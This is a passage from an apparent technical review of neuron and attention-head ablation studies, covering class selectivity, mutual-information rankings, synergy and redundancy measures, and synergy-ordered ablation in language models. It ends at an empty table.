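Amjad and colleagues next ranked and ablated the neurons in each layer separately. In the first layer of the MNIST networks with ReLU neurons and dropout, ablating the 80 neurons with the lowest mutual information was 21.9 points better than random ablation, and ablating the 80 with the highest was 47.4 points worse. Both differences were in the same direction in all 50 networks. In FashionMNIST networks with L2 regularisation, ranked by KL selectivity, ablating the lowest-ranked neurons was also better than random ablation, by 15.2 points, and ablating the highest-ranked was worse, by 30.7 points.

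Each of these tests leaves 20 of the 100 neurons working, so the MNIST figures compare the 20 most informative neurons with the 20 least informative and with a random 20. The most informative 20 did 69.3 points better than the least informative, which is strong evidence that neurons chosen by mutual information can support the task together.

A ranking could also succeed just by putting inactive neurons at the bottom. Ranking by entropy tests this, because entropy measures how much a neuron varies, regardless of class. In the first layer of the FashionMNIST networks, ranking by entropy had only a weak effect and ranking by mutual information had the strongest, so information about the class improved the ranking there.

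In the second layer of the MNIST networks, the order of ablation made no visible difference. Random ablation also did much less harm there than in the first layer, with accuracy 28.9 points higher after 80 ablations. Even ablating the 50 lowest-ranked neurons had a negligible effect. Most neurons in the layer had high scores, which meant they were active and informative, so the authors concluded that many of them were redundant.

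The whole-network and single-layer results are compatible because of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each of several groups reverses when the groups are pooled. The table below is an invented example with three neurons in each of two layers. Damage is the fall in accuracy from ablating the neuron.

| Layer | Mutual information (bits) | Damage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
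| 1 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 3 |

Within each layer, damage rises steadily with mutual information. Across all six neurons, the correlation is about −0.8, because neurons in the second layer have high mutual information but ablating them does less damage. Pooling the layers and ablating the neurons with the lowest scores first would therefore remove the three most important neurons first.

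*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes the cumulative results as evidence that selectivity is beneficial, and infers that redundancy makes single-unit ablation hard to interpret. However, the sign changed only when the ranking stayed within a layer. Cumulative ablation of the whole network still agreed with the 2018 result, so switching to cumulative ablation did not cause the reversal by itself.

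Simpson's paradox may not fully explain the negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, because part of it remained within the early layers. They ablated single feature maps in convolutional networks, whereas Amjad and colleagues tested only fully connected networks, so it is unclear whether cumulative ablation within a layer would change the correlation's sign in convolutional networks too.

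This result implies that researchers who use these scores to prune neurons should compare neurons only within the same layer. Amjad and colleagues suspect that the same applies to pruning by weight size, because typical weights may also differ between layers.

### Where the ranking fails

Sigmoid networks gave much weaker results. In the first layer of MNIST networks with L2 regularisation, ablating the 80 neurons with the lowest mutual information to the mean was 10 points better than random ablation, and ablating the 80 with the highest was 11 points worse. The results of ablating sigmoid neurons to zero varied with the training method. With dropout, ablating the 80 first-layer neurons with the lowest entropy was 42.8 points worse than random ablation.

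Neurons that are nearly always active may explain this last result. A sigmoid neuron whose output stays near 1 has an entropy close to zero, so it is among the first ablated. Setting its output to zero then changes the input to the next layer by a large, constant amount, even if the neuron carried no information about the class.

Combining batch normalisation with dropout also weakened the link between neurons' scores and the damage from ablating them. In the first layer of MNIST networks with ReLU neurons, ablating the 80 neurons with the highest KL selectivity reduced accuracy by only 13 points. Ablating the 80 with the lowest had about the same effect as ablating random neurons (a gap of 0.3 points, p = 0.82). These networks classified images as well as the others did, so poor training does not explain the weaker link.

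Amjad and colleagues suggest that one bit may be too coarse a summary for sigmoid and batch-normalised networks, but their own appendices give some reason to doubt this for sigmoid networks. In an earlier version of the paper, *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) tried two-bit and three-bit scores on sigmoid networks trained on FashionMNIST. The finer scores showed a rise in KL selectivity from the first layer to the second that the one-bit score did not show, but the ablation curves for each layer hardly changed. For batch normalisation, the earlier version offers another possible explanation. More neurons in the deeper layers were active and informative, so the layers may have become redundant enough to withstand ablation in any order.

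The small FashionMNIST network has only 20 neurons in each hidden layer. With L2 regularisation, neurons with higher scores still tended to be more important, though the relationship was weaker than in the larger network. With dropout, the relationship reversed for KL selectivity in the first layer. Ablating neurons with low selectivity did more damage than random ablation, and ablating those with high selectivity did less. The proposed explanation is that such a narrow layer can't spare neurons for single classes and needs each one to carry information about several.

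This is plausible, but the authors did not test it separately. They also saw a negative relationship between mutual information and importance in the second layer of the same network, but dismissed it as spurious because the layer's other curves almost overlapped. They judged from the curves that one reversal was a finding and the other was noise, and that judgement needs an independent check.

### What the shapes of the curves suggest

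Amjad and colleagues also used pairs of curves to describe whole layers. The lowest-first curve shows how many top-ranked neurons suffice, and the highest-first curve shows how many must be removed before accuracy falls to chance. The approximate counts for four layers of the CIFAR-10 networks, all with ReLU neurons, are as follows.

| Network and training | Layer (neurons) | Top neurons that suffice | Top neurons to ablate before classification fails |
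|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | Third (250) | 70 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | Fourth (500) | 100 | 250 |
| Funnel, L2 | Fourth (250) | 30 | 70 |
| Funnel, dropout | Third (500) | 50 | 150 |

In the first row, the two counts agree. The network relies on about 70 neurons, and removing the other 180 does not harm performance. This suggests that those 180 are inactive, and the entropy scores support this.

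In the second row, the top 100 neurons are enough for full accuracy, but classification does not fail completely until about 250 are ablated. The next 150 neurons therefore support some classification when the top 100 are gone, even though they add nothing when the top 100 are present, so at least some of the information they carry must duplicate what the top 100 carry. Ablating neurons one at a time or plotting a curve for random-order ablation would not have separated these two groups.

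The size of the overlap is less certain. Between 100 and 250 ablations, accuracy is between full and chance level, so the spare neurons can only partly replace the top 100. Geiger estimates in his slides that about 250 neurons in this layer are inactive and 50 to 150 are redundant. For the third layer, he estimates there that 40 neurons suffice and that removing 60 destroys performance, while the paper gives 70 for both. These numbers are rough readings of averaged curves, so a difference of ten or twenty neurons between two layers would not mean much.

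Inactive and redundant neurons both make the lowest-first curve flat at the start, but the neurons' scores can help distinguish the two cases. A flat start among neurons with zero entropy suggests inactivity, while a flat start among informative neurons, as in the second layer of the MNIST networks, suggests redundancy.

In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks trained with L2 regularisation, however, ranking neurons by mutual information or KL selectivity did not help. Ablating the lowest-scoring neurons first was no better than ablating the highest-scoring first, random ablation was better than either, and accuracy fell almost linearly. The neurons' outputs varied a good deal from image to image, but each neuron carried little information about the class. The paper interprets this as a possible sign of synergy, in which later layers have to combine several neurons to get any information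 about the class.

The straight-line fall in accuracy is weak evidence for synergy, because accuracy could also fall that way if each neuron made a small, separate contribution. Ablating either neuron of an exclusive-or pair, by contrast, would destroy all the information the pair carries. The low mutual information is better evidence, but a one-bit score misses any information in how strongly a neuron responds.

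The second layer of the funnel network shows how much the one-bit score can miss. More than half of its 750 neurons had zero entropy after training with L2 regularisation. Ablating them reduced accuracy, which would not have happened if they had always been inactive. The paper infers that these neurons were always active and carried information in the size of their outputs, as in its first counterexample. Some of the drop may also have come from replacing their outputs with zero, a value that an always-active neuron never produces.

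When they ablated this layer from the top of the mutual information or KL selectivity ranking, accuracy even improved as they removed the neurons ranked 500 to 600. They suggested that the earlier ablations had left the network with conflicting information, which the later ones removed, but admitted that this seemed far-fetched. More than half of the neurons have zero entropy, so all those below about rank 375 have zero mutual information and zero KL selectivity. The scores therefore don't order the neurons ranked 500 to 600, and differences in their scores can't explain the improvement.

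### Checking the hypotheses about synergy

In information theory, redundancy and synergy describe what neurons' outputs reveal about the class. An ablation curve also depends on how later layers use those outputs. Suppose two duplicate neurons each output 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and a later neuron responds only if their sum exceeds 1.5. The information is fully redundant, yet ablating either duplicate stops the later neuron from ever responding, so the pair would look like an AND gate on the curve. Amjad and colleagues call duplicates redundant because one can replace the other after an adjustment to the outgoing weights, which ablation does not make.

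The single-neuron scores can't settle the matter either. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, set out the reason for two neurons:

I(T₁, T₂; Y) − I(T₁; Y) − I(T₂; Y) = synergy − redundancy

The left side is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for a pair of duplicates that each carry one bit about the class, and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for an exclusive-or pair. These quantities give only the difference between synergy and redundancy, so a system with a lot of both can look the same as a system with neither.

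A layer as a whole can't contain more information about the class than the layer before it, because its only input is that layer's output. But Amjad and colleagues found that single neurons tended to be more informative in later layers, and concluded that these layers are probably more redundant. The same pattern would also appear if redundancy stayed constant and synergy fell.

Partial information decomposition splits the information that a group of neurons has about the class into unique, redundant and synergistic parts, including mixtures such as "available from neuron 3, or from neurons 1 and 2 together". The number of parts grows from 7,579 for five neurons to more than 7.8 million for six, whereas ranking a layer of 100 neurons takes only 100 scores. Amjad and colleagues therefore present ordered ablation as a source of hypotheses that needs little computation, and that a decomposition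 or an approximation to one could later check.

The first attempt to check them seemed to contradict them. Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, trained 20 MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. They measured the O-information of groups made up of several neurons and the class label:

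Ω(Z) = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σⱼ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z∖Zⱼ)]

Z is a group of n variables, and Z∖Zⱼ is the group without variable j. A positive Ω means that redundancy dominates, as in three identical bits, which give Ω = 1. A negative Ω means that synergy dominates, as in two bits and their exclusive-or, which give Ω = −1. Clauw and colleagues searched each layer for the groups with the highest and lowest Ω. They found that redundancy dominated the early layers and synergy dominated the last, whereas Amjad and colleagues had suggested that the later layers were redundant.

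The contradiction is less direct than it looks, because the O-information is also a difference and can't measure redundancy and synergy separately. It also counts overlap between neurons that is unrelated to the class. For example, three duplicate neurons that carry no information about the class still have an O-information of 1 when grouped with the label. The redundancy in the early layers might therefore be shared information about strokes or pixels. The layers were also much narrower than the 100-neuron layers in which Amjad and colleagues found redundancy on MNIST.

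Clauw and colleagues also retrained sub-networks from their original starting weights. Sub-networks of the most synergistic neurons lost the least accuracy, and those chosen by mutual information did about as well as random ones. This is evidence about which neurons can learn the task, but it doesn't establish which ones the trained network relied on.

Ehrlich and colleagues carried out a full decomposition, but only for layers of five neurons. They trained MNIST networks whose neurons could take only eight values, and calculated how many neurons an observer would need, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the class. A value of 1 means single neurons are enough. An exclusive-or of two neurons scores 1.89, close to the maximum of 2. The measure fell from one hidden layer to the next and during training. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, it came close to 1 in the small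 layers near the output.

This supports the suggestion by Amjad and colleagues that neurons in later layers are informative individually and not only as a group. It also points the opposite way from the result of Clauw and colleagues, although the two measures differ. It does not establish that later layers are redundant, because the value is 1 whether one neuron or all five contain the information. When Ehrlich and colleagues applied an alternative measure of synergy to the same layers, they found no steady decline with depth. Sampling five neurons at a time would not extend the result to wide layers, because information that seems to need several of the sampled neurons may be available from one neuron outside the sample, and information that needs more than five will not show up at all.

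There is clearer support for a separate hypothesis that Amjad and colleagues left for later work, that dropout encourages redundancy. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons either to copy one of two input bits or to compute their exclusive-or. Dropout significantly increased the measured redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks. They then ablated neurons in order of their average synergy with the others in the layer. Removing the most synergistic neurons hurt performance more than removing the least synergistic, especially in the exclusive-or networks, which stayed fragile even after training with dropout. In the copying networks trained with dropout, removing synergistic neurons did not disrupt performance until more than half of the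 neurons were gone.

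## Class-selective units, tested on single classes and by training

Morcos et al. and Amjad et al. tested whether selective units matter by ablating units in trained networks and measuring performance over all classes together. Later, some researchers measured accuracy on one class at a time and found that a single unit can matter a great deal to a few classes. Others trained new networks under pressure to be less selective, and these networks did about as well on average. The experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and use convolutional image models that are small by current standards.

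### One class at a time

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured how much ablating a unit reduced accuracy on each class. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then ablated one feature map at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero, and tested the network on held-out images.

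One feature map in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Ablating a feature map that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 percentage points.

Overall accuracy barely changes because it is an average over 365 classes. A loss of 50 points on one class lowers the average by only 0.14 points, and small gains on other classes can cancel that. For more than half of the feature maps in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, ablating the map lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no ablation lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

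The damage to the worst-hit class tends to overstate a unit's importance, though, because it is the largest of 365 changes. Almost any ablation shifts some predictions, and one class will always lose the most. To find out how much of the damage came from picking the largest change, Zhou and colleagues needed a control that removed something other than a unit.

The outputs of a layer with n units are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, with one axis for each unit. The researchers rotated the axes at random, set the coordinate along one new axis to zero, and reversed the rotation. Rotating and reversing has no effect by itself, so any damage comes from losing that direction.

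Suppose a layer has two units, with outputs 4 and 0. Ablating the first leaves 0 and 0. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, one new axis weights the two units equally, and removing the output along it leaves 2 and −2. Half of the first unit's signal remains, and the second unit's output changes. In a layer of n units, removing a random direction removes on average only 1/n of each unit's own signal. Removing a random direction will therefore leave information about a class mostly intact if one unit holds it, but should do as much harm as removing a unit if the information isn't aligned with particular units.

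In the last convolutional layers of both AlexNet and ResNet18, ablating units reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more than ablating randomly rotated directions did. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny. This is good evidence that class-specific information lines up with single units more than it would by chance. It does not show that units are the best directions to study, because random directions are a weak baseline.

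### Where selectivity predicts the damage

The same experiments show how the 2018 result can be correct but misleading. In the AlexNet trained on Places, removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. Only the total size of a unit's weights predicted both effects.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class removing a unit would harm most. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets and tested it on the units of two others, which differed only in their random starting weights. Given a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, the classifier correctly predicted the most harmed class 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. Selectivity therefore helps predict which class will be harmed most, although the prediction was wrong for most units.

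These effects also depend on how the network was trained. When the researchers applied dropout to half of the feature maps in AlexNet's last convolutional layer at each training step, ablating any one map in that layer did much less damage to its worst-hit class, but ablating units in the preceding layer did more damage. Batch normalisation reduced the damage to the worst-hit class in every convolutional layer. A network trained with either method may therefore recognise waterfalls just as well without depending heavily on any single unit.

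### Ablating the units that one class needs

To see how many units a class depends on, Zhou and colleagues ablated units one at a time, each time choosing the unit that most lowered accuracy on that class, given the units already removed. Ablating five units lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 points on average across all the scene classes, and ablating ten lowered it by more than 40. Ablating random units made almost no difference. They appear to have chosen the units and measured the damage on the same images, which would overstate the effect somewhat, because some units would be chosen for quirks of those images.

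Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this problem by using training images to choose units and held-out images to measure the damage. They studied the 512 feature maps in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they ranked the feature maps by how much ablating each one alone lowered accuracy on that class. They then set groups of them to zero together. The results for ski resorts were as follows.

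| Feature maps ablated | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two columns use different scales. The ski resort figures are balanced accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two groups weighted equally, so a network that never answered "ski resort" would score 50%. If the intact network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, its score of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and the score of 64.0% after the four ablations means that the network then recognises about 28%. The ablations removed a little over half of the network's performance above chance.

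Within this layer, then, the top 20 feature maps are necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts. The results were similar on average across all 365 classes, where ablating a class's top 20 maps left its balanced accuracy at 53.0% and ablating the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

The network also uses the 20 feature maps to recognise scenes other than ski resorts. Removing them lowered accuracy over all classes by 0.7 points. If accuracy on one class fell from 100% to zero, the drop would be only 0.27 points, so other scenes must have lost accuracy too. This makes sense because the four most important feature maps for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, which all appear in other scenes. Bau and colleagues found these matches by comparing the regions of an image where each feature map was most active with the regions that a separate model had labelled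 as objects, materials or colours.

A detector for trees is active on many classes, so its class selectivity may be modest. The feature maps that were important to many classes best matched a recognisable concept, while those important to one class or none matched less well. The ski resort result therefore supports the importance of units for objects that many scenes share. Morcos and colleagues had said they did not test this kind of selectivity. The result is not direct evidence about class-selective units, because the units were ranked by how much damage ablating them caused, regardless of their selectivity.

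In another experiment, Bau and colleagues did rank units by what they respond to. They used a network that generates pictures of churches, and ranked the feature maps of one layer by how well their activity matched the trees in its pictures. Ablating the top 20 removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. A unit's response was a good guide to its function here, although nearly half of the tree pixels remained.

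### Training networks to be less selective

Ablating units in a trained network can't show whether the network needed selective units in order to learn. If units had been prevented from becoming so selective during training, the network might have learned to recognise waterfalls another way. A selective unit might also help early in training but be redundant by the end, so that ablating it then does no harm.

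Leavitt and Morcos therefore intervened in training itself, in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They added a term to the loss:

loss = −Σ_c y_c log ŷ_c − α μ_SI

The first part is the usual classification loss, in which y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the network's probability for class c. In the second part, μ_SI is the average selectivity of the feature maps, measured with the 2018 index. The authors averaged within each convolutional layer first and then across layers, so that layers with many feature maps would not dominate the average. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective in any classifier.

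Training minimises the loss, so a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. With α = −1, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, and reducing selectivity to 0.22 lowers the loss by 0.13. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different random starts at each setting. They used two residual architectures and one similar to VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs.

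| Network and dataset | Usual average selectivity | Reduced to | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG-16 type, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | Fell by 0.5 points |
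| VGG-16 type, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | Fell by about 1 point |

Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at α = 0.1, the smallest value tested. ResNet18's accuracy had fallen to about 25% by α = 5. In ResNet20, many units stopped responding to any image as α rose. This could have explained the loss of accuracy, but accuracy still collapsed with a variant of ReLU that prevents units from becoming unresponsive.

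Networks of these kinds can therefore do without most of the selectivity they normally learn. This is less surprising given how much information a unit with low selectivity can carry. For example, if a unit always outputs 3 for five of ten equally common classes and 2 for the other five, its selectivity is only about 0.10, but its output provides one bit of information about the class. The penalty discourages units that respond to one class far more than to the rest, but the network can still use units like this one.

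A network could also satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units into weighted sums of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sums with the highest selectivity. In the network as a whole, this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity rather than just moving it. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. The network may still have been able to use selective combinations in those layers, and ablation had suggested that selective units matter most to single classes in late layers.

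Results were similarly suggestive when the penalty applied to only part of the network. Discouraging selectivity in the first three layers improved ResNet18 and had little or no effect on ResNet20. Discouraging it in the last three layers improved ResNet18 by less than half a point at best and made ResNet20 worse.

The two-point gain in ResNet18 is weaker evidence that selective units harm an ordinary network. Many penalties improve test accuracy by limiting how closely a network can fit its training data, and neither of the CIFAR-10 networks gained anything from this one. The experiments also measured accuracy over all classes together, so they do not show whether accuracy on particular classes fell when selectivity was reduced. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) reports that Leavitt and Morcos, in later work, found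 less selective networks more robust to natural distortions of images and more selective ones more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network.

### Selective units in the first epoch

Ranadive and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, looked early in training for the reason networks learn selective units if they can do without them. They tracked selectivity in ResNet-50, a residual network whose layers form four successive modules, as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in every module during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). It then fell back within a few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

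They ran cumulative ablations at different points in training, removing feature maps from one module at a time, either in random order or with the most selective first. To compare epochs, they rescaled accuracy so that every curve started at 100. In the first and third modules, removing the most selective feature maps did more damage in early epochs than in later ones. This trend was less clear in the second module. Random ablation did about the same damage throughout training.

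This shows that selective units became less important as training went on. But random ablation did more damage than selective ablation in those modules at every epoch, so the result does not show that selective units were ever more important than other units there. In the last module, however, removing the most selective feature maps did more damage than random ablation throughout training.

The stronger evidence comes from training. The researchers applied the 2020 penalty to the first three modules with α = −20, far stronger than the settings that had worked well before, and varied when the penalty started and stopped.

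| When the penalty applied | Result |
|---|---|
| From the start of training onward | Accuracy much lower, with no recovery after 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | Accuracy close to that of an ordinary network |
| First four epochs only | Accuracy low at first, but recovered by about epoch 20 |

The penalty did lasting harm only when it was applied throughout training. Training normally for one epoch before applying it prevented most of the harm, as did removing it after four epochs. Ranadive and colleagues call the presence of selective units early in training critical. The recovery in the last row suggests a weaker claim, that a network needs some period in which it is free to become selective, and that it normally does so in the first epoch.

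The strength of the penalty can't be the whole explanation. An average selectivity of 0.3 would add 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the 6.9 classification loss of a network guessing evenly among 1,000 classes. By epoch 5 the classification loss is much smaller, so the penalty is relatively larger, yet it did little damage then. With α = −1, the penalty made little difference no matter when it began, which fits the earlier finding that moderate reductions in selectivity are harmless. Encouraging selectivity in the early epochs also lowered accuracy.

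It is still unclear why early selectivity would help. In the first epochs, the early and late modules produced unusually similar patterns of activity. The researchers suggest that the network is close to linear at that stage, and that later layers can reuse class-selective responses from earlier ones as a crude shortcut, but they did not test this separately. The effect does not seem to require an early surge in every module. ResNet18 and ResNet34 showed the surge only in their last two modules and still did worse when the penalty applied from the start.

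### What remains in dispute

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once each design is matched to its question.

| Experiment | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Ablate a selective unit and measure overall accuracy | Does this network's average performance depend on the unit? |
| Ablate it and measure each class | Which classes depend on it in this network? |
| Ablate random directions for comparison | Does class information line up with units more than chance would produce? |
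| Penalise selectivity throughout training | Can training reach the same accuracy with less selective units? |
| Start or stop the penalty at different epochs | When in training does selectivity help? |

The ablation result is the relevant one for explaining why a particular classifier has stopped recognising waterfalls. For a general account of how networks classify images, it matters more that networks remain accurate when selectivity is much lower.

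Researchers still draw different conclusions about single units. Zhou and colleagues conclude that interpreting them is meaningful and necessary, and Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detectors they found have a real role in classification. In a position paper, Leavitt and Morcos argue that studying class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring", and that researchers should concentrate on patterns spread across many units. The evidence does not establish this for units in general, because the penalty acts only on selectivity for classes and leaves open whether networks need units that detect objects, textures or edges.

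Ukita's 2018 work on orientation selectivity, a unit's preference for edges at a particular angle, is a reason to distinguish it from class selectivity. According to *Selectivity considered harmful*, Ukita found that convolutional networks with more orientation-selective units tended to generalise better, and that ablating highly orientation-selective units lowered accuracy more than ablating less selective ones. An edge at a given angle is useful for recognising almost any class, so a unit that detects it can be highly selective for orientation but hardly selective for class.

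Researchers also dispute whether single units are the right parts to ablate. A class can be read from a unit even if the network doesn't rely on that unit. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a layer's outputs, pick out highly selective units as the most important. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) propose using ablation to test whether the network relies on them. Ablation can also test combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos suggest finding combinations that respond to a feature, such as curves, and comparing the damage from ablating them with the damage from ablating single curve-selective units, on images that contain round objects. If ablating the combinations does more damage, the network relies more on distributed patterns than on single units. The random rotations of 2018 were a first step towards this comparison, but none of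 their directions were chosen because they responded to a particular feature.

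## Ablation ordered by synergy in language models

Scores that evaluate each unit separately, such as class selectivity and mutual information, can't detect synergy. In 2026, two research teams ranked the attention heads of language models by a measure of their synergy with other heads. Both found that ablating the most synergistic heads first does more damage than ablating heads in random order. However, the most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while a random order takes heads from every layer, so the extra damage could come from the heads' location rather than their synergy.

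Proca and colleagues ablated neurons in order of synergy in very small networks. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to large language models. The two papers share three authors.

### Splitting the information from two sources

Partial information decomposition splits the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry about a target Y into four parts: redundant information R, synergistic information S, and the information unique to each source, U₁ and U₂. Three equations relate these parts.

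- I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S
- I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁
- I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, give an example with one bit each of unique, redundant and synergistic information. The target is the result of three coin flips. Source 1 contains the first flip, the second flip, and the third flip scrambled with a random key. Source 2 contains the second flip and the key. The first flip is unique to source 1, the second is redundant, and the third is synergistic because neither the scrambled flip nor the key reveals anything about it alone. Source 1 alone provides two bits, source 2 alone provides one, and together they provide all three.

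An experimenter can measure the three quantities on the left of the equations, but the right side has four unknowns, so solving for them requires a separate definition of one of them. A common choice, minimum mutual information, sets R to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Synergy is then the information the pair provides beyond the more informative source alone. In the coin example, this gives the correct values, R = 1 and S = 3 − 2 = 1.

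The definition does less well when the target is two coin flips and each source contains one of them. Intuitively, each source provides one unique bit, but minimum mutual information gives one redundant bit and one synergistic bit. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that this measure can be positive for uncorrelated sources, and say that it gives an upper bound on redundancy. The equations fix the difference between S and R, so overstating redundancy overstates synergy by the same amount. Other definitions avoid this problem, but no single definition can have all the properties researchers want, and Riedl and Rosas conclude that none is best for every purpose.

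### From pairs of heads to an ablation order

With just six sources, a full decomposition has millions of parts, and language models have hundreds or thousands of attention heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues therefore decomposed the information only in pairs of heads. A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs.

The researchers gave each model about sixty short prompts in six categories, ranging from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue. The model generated 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per prompt. At every token, they recorded the norm, or length, of each head's output vector. This reduces a head's behaviour on one prompt to a series of 100 numbers.

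For each pair of heads, they then measured how much information the two current numbers provide about the next two. The method, integrated information decomposition, classifies this information as redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second, or synergistic, both at the current token and at the next, which gives 16 combinations. The paper's synergy score is the information that is synergistic at both steps, and its redundancy score is the information that is redundant at both.

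A head's synergy is the average synergy of all pairs that include it, and its redundancy is calculated the same way. The researchers ranked the heads on each average and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. The following invented example has four heads, with rank 4 the highest.

| Head | Average synergy (rank) | Average redundancy (rank) | Difference of ranks | Place in ablation order |
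|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 (3) | 0.02 (1) | 2 | 1st |
| B | 0.50 (4) | 0.30 (3) | 1 | 2nd |
| C | 0.01 (1) | 0.04 (2) | −1 | 3rd |
| D | 0.05 (2) | 0.60 (4) | −2 | 4th |

Head B has the most synergy, but A comes first because it has so little redundancy. If ablating heads in this order does unusual damage, it could be because the top heads are synergistic or because few other heads duplicate them. Ranking by each score separately would help tell these two explanations apart.

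The score also ignores the direction of a head's output. A head could output one vector for "Paris" and a different vector of the same length for "Rome", and its series of norms would be the same. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification. The score also doesn't take the model's answer into account. Amjad and colleagues measured information about the correct class, whereas this score measures information about the heads' own next norms. Two heads could be highly synergistic even if no later layer used their outputs, so only an intervention can show whether a high-scoring head affects what the model writes.

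The average ranks by layer formed an inverted U, with the most synergistic heads in the middle layers and the most redundant in the early and late layers. The pattern appeared in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the units were experts. In Pythia-1B, which has public snapshots from its training, the pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually. The paper calls the middle region a "synergistic core" and compares it with a similar pattern in the human brain.

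### Ablating heads and adding noise

In the cumulative experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ablated the most synergistic units first and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

divergence = (1/T) Σₜ Σₓ pₜ(x) log [pₜ(x) / qₜ(x)]

Here pₜ(x) and qₜ(x) are the probabilities that the intact and ablated models assign to token x at position t, and T is the length of the response. Both models receive the text that the intact model generated. If the ablated model continued its own text instead, one changed word could alter everything after it, and the comparison would mix the direct effect of ablation with the effect of different preceding text.

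In all four models tested, divergence rose faster in the synergistic order than in random order. The random curve averages five orders, and the paper plots their standard deviation. It does not plot a curve for the reverse order, with the most redundant units first, or state the replacement value. Divergence alone can't show whether the model got worse.

A separate test measured harm to accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The researchers added random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads, the most redundant heads, or a random subset. Noise in the synergistic heads lowered accuracy the most, and noise in the redundant heads lowered it the least. Adding noise is not ablation, because a noisy head still responds to the input and also passes errors to later layers. The result is still consistent with the divergence result, and it adds a comparison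 with redundant heads.

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the most synergistic half gave higher MATH accuracy than training a random half, by about 1.4 standard deviations over five runs each. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. These results are evidence about which heads are most useful to train, which may differ from the heads the original model relied on.

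### Synergy or depth?

The comparison with random orders has the same weakness that Amjad and colleagues found in whole-network rankings, because highly synergistic heads come mostly from the middle layers, while a random set of the same size comes from all of them. The January 2026 version of the paper doesn't describe a control that removes random heads from the same layers, and its appendix contains only the prompts.

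| Result of the control | Interpretation |
|---|---|
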